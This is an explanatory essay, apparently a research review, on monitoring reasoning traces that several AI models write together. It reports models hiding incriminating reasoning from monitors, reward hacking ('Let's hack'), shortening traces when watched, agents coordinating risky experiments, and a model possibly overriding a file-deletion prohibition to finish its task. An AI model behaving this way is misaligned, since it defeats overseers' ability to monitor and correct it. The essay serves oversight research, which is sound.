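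In one of AISI's tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report, GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems estimated to take about six.

If such a model contributed to a shared trace, it could skip far more steps than earlier models could, and a person or a weaker model reading the trace might need those steps to follow the reasoning.

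### Training pressure on traces

Models often write openly about misbehaving in their traces, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Penalizing such thoughts could teach a model to hide them instead of behaving better. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI warned of this risk in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), which Davies and Bearman cite. The same risk made OpenAI wary of showing traces to users.

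Korbak and colleagues describe less direct forms of the same pressure. The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so training a model to write pleasing answers may change its trace too. Developers may also read traces to find flaws in their training tasks, fix the flaws and train again. Over many rounds, this could favour models whose traces reveal less.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* restated the company's commitment not to put direct training pressure on the traces of its leading models. Six months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. If the company kept its commitment, avoiding direct pressure is not enough to preserve monitorability.

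More recent work suggests that training can also make traces more revealing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its trace is informative about its output. The method measures this by mutual information, or how much the trace improves a prediction of the output. For example, if a reader who has only the gem problem gives the model a 50% chance of answering 595, and raises this to 100% after reading the trace, the trace has supplied one bit of information.

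The method needs no monitor or examples labelled as good or bad, so it doesn't reward a model for getting past a particular monitor. It improved monitorability in all three models the researchers tried it on. The traces of all three had become less revealing, in one case through training against a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* leaves open whether the gains would survive further training or deliberate evasion. They may also shrink as models become able to do more without a reasoning trace.

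Several methods for sharing reasoning also reward models for what they write in their traces, such as text that helps a partner or steps that a larger model scores highly. None of these rewards penalizes a model for revealing bad intentions, so the warning from Baker and colleagues about such penalties doesn't apply directly. But the rewards still shape the reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues say may make it a less faithful record.

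The effect probably depends on the partner. A receiver that has not trained with the provider needs fairly ordinary wording, which should also help a human reader. Models that learn together could develop abbreviations that work for them and mean little to anyone else. This has some precedent in two earlier studies, cited by Korbak and colleagues, in which language models drifted from readable English when training rewarded only outcomes. One of the studies, by Lazaridou and colleagues (2020), was about communication between agents. Keeping the partner frozen, as Liang and colleagues did, should limit the drift because only one side can change.

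### How much control models have over their traces

A model can hide something in its trace only if it can control what it writes there. To measure this ability, OpenAI built more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, adding a given word to every sentence or avoiding a keyword. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

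*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* describes OpenAI's tests of whether 13 reasoning models could follow instructions about how to reason, such as working through a genetics problem without the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions only 5% of the time. No leading model at the time scored above 15.4%, and the lowest score was 0.1%. Models often noted in their reasoning that they had broken the instruction, then broke it again. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores only slightly.

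These results were out of date by September. According to Forkast, a news site, the score rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its trace, though it found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text. Other companies' models have changed less. Davies and Bearman report a slight increase for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, and none for Google's Gemini 4 Argon once Google accounted for the length of the trace.

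It isn't clear what drives these changes. In OpenAI's March tests, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut the score of a 7-billion-parameter model by more than a factor of ten. In November, Pachocki and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can both increase control over the trace. The effect may depend on the tasks or the size of the model. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, Chen, McCarthy and colleagues hypothesize that training pressure on traces might explain the unusually high score of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

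OpenAI's test measures whether a model can follow an instruction about its trace, not whether it would hide anything on its own initiative. In a shared trace, a provider with good control could help the receiver by following instructions to number its steps or mark uncertain figures, but it could also leave out whatever it had reason to omit. A high score is therefore a reason for an overseer to check more carefully, not proof that the trace is misleading.

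### Reasoning that continues after the answer has settled

A trace can also mislead when the model isn't trying to hide anything, because the model may have settled on its answer long before writing it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, measured how often this happens in nine open-weight models on seven reasoning benchmarks. At the end of each step, they used the model's internal state to estimate the probability of the correct answer, and counted the model as committed if it was above 30%. They then checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet.

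Suppose a trace has ten steps, the internal signal passes 30% at step 3, and the answer first appears in the text at step 8. The two measures agree at steps 1 and 2, when neither shows the answer, and at steps 8 to 10, when both do. They disagree at steps 3 to 7, so they agree on 50% of the steps.

Average agreement across models and benchmarks was 61.9%. It varied widely by task, from 91.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of logic problems to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a set of planning problems. Of the mismatches the researchers detected, 58.0% were steps that a model wrote after its internal signal had stabilized. Replacing the text of such steps changed final-answer accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

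Li and colleagues call these steps confabulated, but only to describe their timing. A student who already knows the answer may still check it, and the check would matter if it failed. The method also tracks only one answer, so it can miss other work a step does inside the model. However, an overseer who reads a long deliberation can't assume the model is still undecided.

This suggests that the handover may be a good time to correct a mistake in a shared trace. The provider's internal state may already be fixed on 805 gems, but the text doesn't carry that state to the receiver, which forms its own from what it reads. Correcting "210 rubies" before the handover could therefore have more effect than correcting it late in the provider's own reasoning. This is an inference, and it would fail if the receiver's answer were fixed as soon as it read the question.

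### When a model can do without its trace

Puduppully and colleagues tested a more extreme separation between trace and answer by training some of their small models on word problems paired with traces from different problems. The models learned to write traces about the wrong quantities, and none was a valid solution. Yet the models correctly answered 82% of problems that were no longer than those in training.

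That average comes largely from short problems. The models solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen, the longest in training. On even longer problems, they scored 16–20%, little better than the roughly 15% they would get by always answering zero. A model trained on valid traces solved 98.8% of the problems with fifteen operations.

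These results fit the argument about working memory. The models could apparently solve short problems internally, so it didn't matter what they wrote. On long problems they needed intermediate results, and a trace about something else couldn't supply them. A trace is therefore likely to be most informative to an overseer when the task is hard for the model that writes it. Even then, the steps may not be valid, as experiments with scrambled training traces showed.

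The researchers mismatched the training data on purpose, so the 82% is not an estimate of how often real traces are irrelevant.

### A trace as a message

OpenAI, Li and colleagues, and Puduppully and colleagues all studied traces that a single model wrote. Their experiments can't directly show whether a trace becomes more or less revealing when several models write it, and there are reasons to expect either outcome.

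Korbak and colleagues value a reasoning model's trace partly because it is closer to scratch work than to a finished answer. Developers usually reward the answer, which pushes the model to make it look helpful and harmless. The trace is under less of that pressure, so it may include intentions that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. A trace written for another model is partly a message, and if training rewards its effect on the reader, it may come to resemble an answer.

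A model can write differently when it is told that its reasoning will be read. In one of OpenAI's tests, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, just telling GPT-6 Astra that a monitor was present could make it shorten its trace disproportionately. A model might react differently to another model that has to continue its work. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same problems and telling it that nobody will read its trace, that another model will continue it, or that a monitor will check it. They could then compare which facts and doubts it leaves out in each case.

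Writing for a partner could also make a trace clearer. If a weaker receiver has to finish the gem problem, the provider has to write down the number of rubies, even if it could work out the total without writing that number. Roytburg and colleagues found that small models were better at flagging errors in mathematical traces that were easier to continue, but this was not true of scientific traces.

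A trace that convinces its reader can still be wrong. If training rewards a provider whenever the receiver agrees with it, the provider may learn to leave out signs of uncertainty. Rewarding correct final answers would be safer, but it could still favour confident wording if receivers perform better when they don't check. An overseer would then have a trace that is easy to read but gives too little indication of where it might be wrong.

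### Which model is responsible for a step

Software can easily record which model wrote each token of a shared trace, though even a complete record doesn't settle which model is responsible. Without such a record, models probably can't tell which of them wrote what, since those tested by Napa and colleagues were no better at spotting changes in their own reasoning than in another model's.

Speculative decoding preserves the large model's output probabilities, so it makes sense to hold that model responsible for every token, even if a small model drafted most of them. SpecReason does not guarantee that the probabilities are preserved. If the small model wrongly writes "210 rubies", the large model's approval lets the mistake into the answer.

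Developers can rerun a task with one model replaced to measure how much difference that model makes. The results can show which repairs would work, but not how to divide responsibility for errors between the models. Suppose a writer makes a serious mistake in 20% of traces and a checker misses half of these mistakes, so 10% of the final answers are wrong. Replacing either model with a perfect one would prevent all of these errors, so each model appears to be responsible for the whole 10%.

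Faithfulness is also more complicated when several models write the reasoning. A step might accurately record how its writer got a result but have no effect on the model that continues, or it might be a made-up justification that the next model relies on. To find out why the writer chose a step, an overseer has to examine the writer's computation. Finding out why the group acted as it did requires altering the step and checking whether the other models act differently.

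Some behaviour may be visible only across several models' reasoning. Puduppully and colleagues describe an investigation in which METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, read the raw traces of a large group of interacting agents. METR reported that the agents coordinated and recruited others into risky experiments, and that one considered sacrificing its own success for the good of the group. An overseer who read only one agent's trace might have missed the coordination. A single shared trace would keep the evidence together, but it would also make it more important to record which model wrote each part.

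Reasoning that several models write can be hard for people to follow even when they have full access to it. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI, in a report on misbehaving agents, printed plain-language interpretations next to extracts from the sub-agents' reasoning. They presume that OpenAI thought readers would find the extracts hard to follow.

### Redirecting reasoning midway

Li and Goyal hoped that an overseer could insert a correction into a shared trace and let the work continue. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) offers some support for this. It proposes guiding a model's behaviour by intervening in its reasoning, and reports significant improvements in following instructions, giving priority to the right ones, and safety.

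The result shows that such text can influence a model usefully, but it does not show that the model would reject harmful text delivered the same way.

A model can learn to resist distraction without also resisting correction. Reinforcement learning improved both recoverability and guidability in Li and Goyal's small models. But the recovery training by Kim and colleagues also made a model more likely to abandon correct openings. The outcome seems to depend on whether training teaches a model to judge the inserted text or simply to distrust it.

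A safety correction is harder to judge than a mathematical one. A model can check whether there are 140 rubies by subtracting 35 from 175, but it can't check "you are not allowed to delete these files" by calculation, because permission depends on facts outside the problem. If deleting the files is the quickest way to finish the task, a model that is good at ignoring irrelevant text might treat the correction as another distraction. This is an inference, since Li and Goyal tested only right and wrong answers, but it is a reason not to use their scores to measure safety.

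Training models to resist malicious instructions could make the problem worse. In a prompt injection attack, text from an outside source, such as a website, tries to redirect an agent. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks in an internal test, compared with 96.23% before, so about one-eighteenth as many succeeded. An overseer would want a model to resist an attack in another model's contribution, but a genuine correction might look much the same to the model, especially if it appears unlabeled in the middle of another model's text.

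Overseers could avoid some of this confusion by sending corrections through a separate channel that only they can use, so a model wouldn't have to guess from the wording whether a correction came from an overseer. OpenAI already trains its models to give some sources of instructions priority over others, and Astra scored 99.99% on its tests of this ability. The models that continue the trace would also need to receive the correction, or one of them might undo the change.

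To test whether a model can be both steerable and safe, researchers would have to vary the content and the source of an insertion separately. The model should follow a sound correction from the overseer and reject a harmful instruction from another model. It should also use good advice from another model without treating it as an order. The hardest case is a mistaken correction from the overseer. Ideally, the model would pause and point out the problem rather than follow the correction blindly or ignore it.

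Corrections can also make a trace misleading as evidence. If an overseer writes "I should ask for permission first" into a trace, a later reader could mistake it for the model's own caution, so the record should label the overseer's words too. If developers then train models on corrected traces, the training directly shapes the reasoning, and a model might learn to write the cautious sentence without becoming more cautious. Korbak and colleagues nonetheless think some interventions in reasoning could improve a model's behaviour enough to justify a small loss of monitorability.

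### What developers could disclose

If monitorability is changing this quickly, outsiders need a way to track it. Davies and Bearman propose five indicators, one for each condition for monitoring. The reasoning trace must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, people must be able to read it, it must be faithful, monitors must catch harmful behaviour, and the trace must help them do so.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* draws its indicators from 21 candidates. The researchers scored each candidate from 1 to 5 on qualities such as how informative it is and whether outsiders could verify it, then consulted about ten experts. The July 2026 workshop version proposed five indicators, including access to traces. The November revision adds details of a model's architecture, because a trace can still exist after the model has stopped depending on it.

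The first two columns of the table below summarize the proposal. The last column is an inference about what would have to change for traces with several authors.

| Indicator | What the developer would provide | What a shared trace would require |
|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw traces and relevant design details, for qualified outsiders | The same for every contributing model, plus a record of who wrote what |
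| Naturalness | An average legibility score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) | Separate scores for each model and for the text around handovers |
| Faithfulness | Results from several tests of whether the trace reflects the model's reasoning | Tests of each step's effect on its writer and on the models that continue |
| Detection | The share of harmful behaviours that the monitoring system misses | Test cases in which harm results only from several models' combined contributions |
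| Uplift | Monitoring results with actions only, traces only, and both | A comparison between reading one model's part and reading the whole trace |

Naturalness would need the least change, because readers can judge whether text is understandable without knowing who wrote it. Faithfulness would need the most change. Davies and Bearman recommend several tests because a trace can be unfaithful in different ways. One test adds a cue that influences the answer and checks whether the trace acknowledges it. Another alters the trace and checks whether performance drops. A third rewords the trace while keeping its apparent meaning, to check whether the exact wording carries hidden information.

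The rewording test could be useful when one model passes its reasoning to another. If the receiver does worse with a paraphrase of the provider's message, the original wording may have carried something that a human reader would miss. But the drop could have a harmless cause, such as the change in style that lowered accuracy in von Recum and colleagues' paraphrasing test. Researchers would need to compare several paraphrases, including some that keep the original's expressions of doubt, before concluding that the models were using a code.

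Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three fully reported uplift but only partly reported the other four indicators. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting all five is feasible because at least one developer has reported each, but for most indicators they are counting partial reports. The companies also use different tests, which makes their results hard to compare.

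Disclosure doesn't guarantee that a developer will preserve monitorability. OpenAI reported that monitorability had declined in GPT-6 Astra and released the model anyway. Shared traces would create another gap in disclosure, because each company could report good results for its own model without anyone testing the models together. A business that connects models from two companies would be the natural tester, but it would need raw traces from both.
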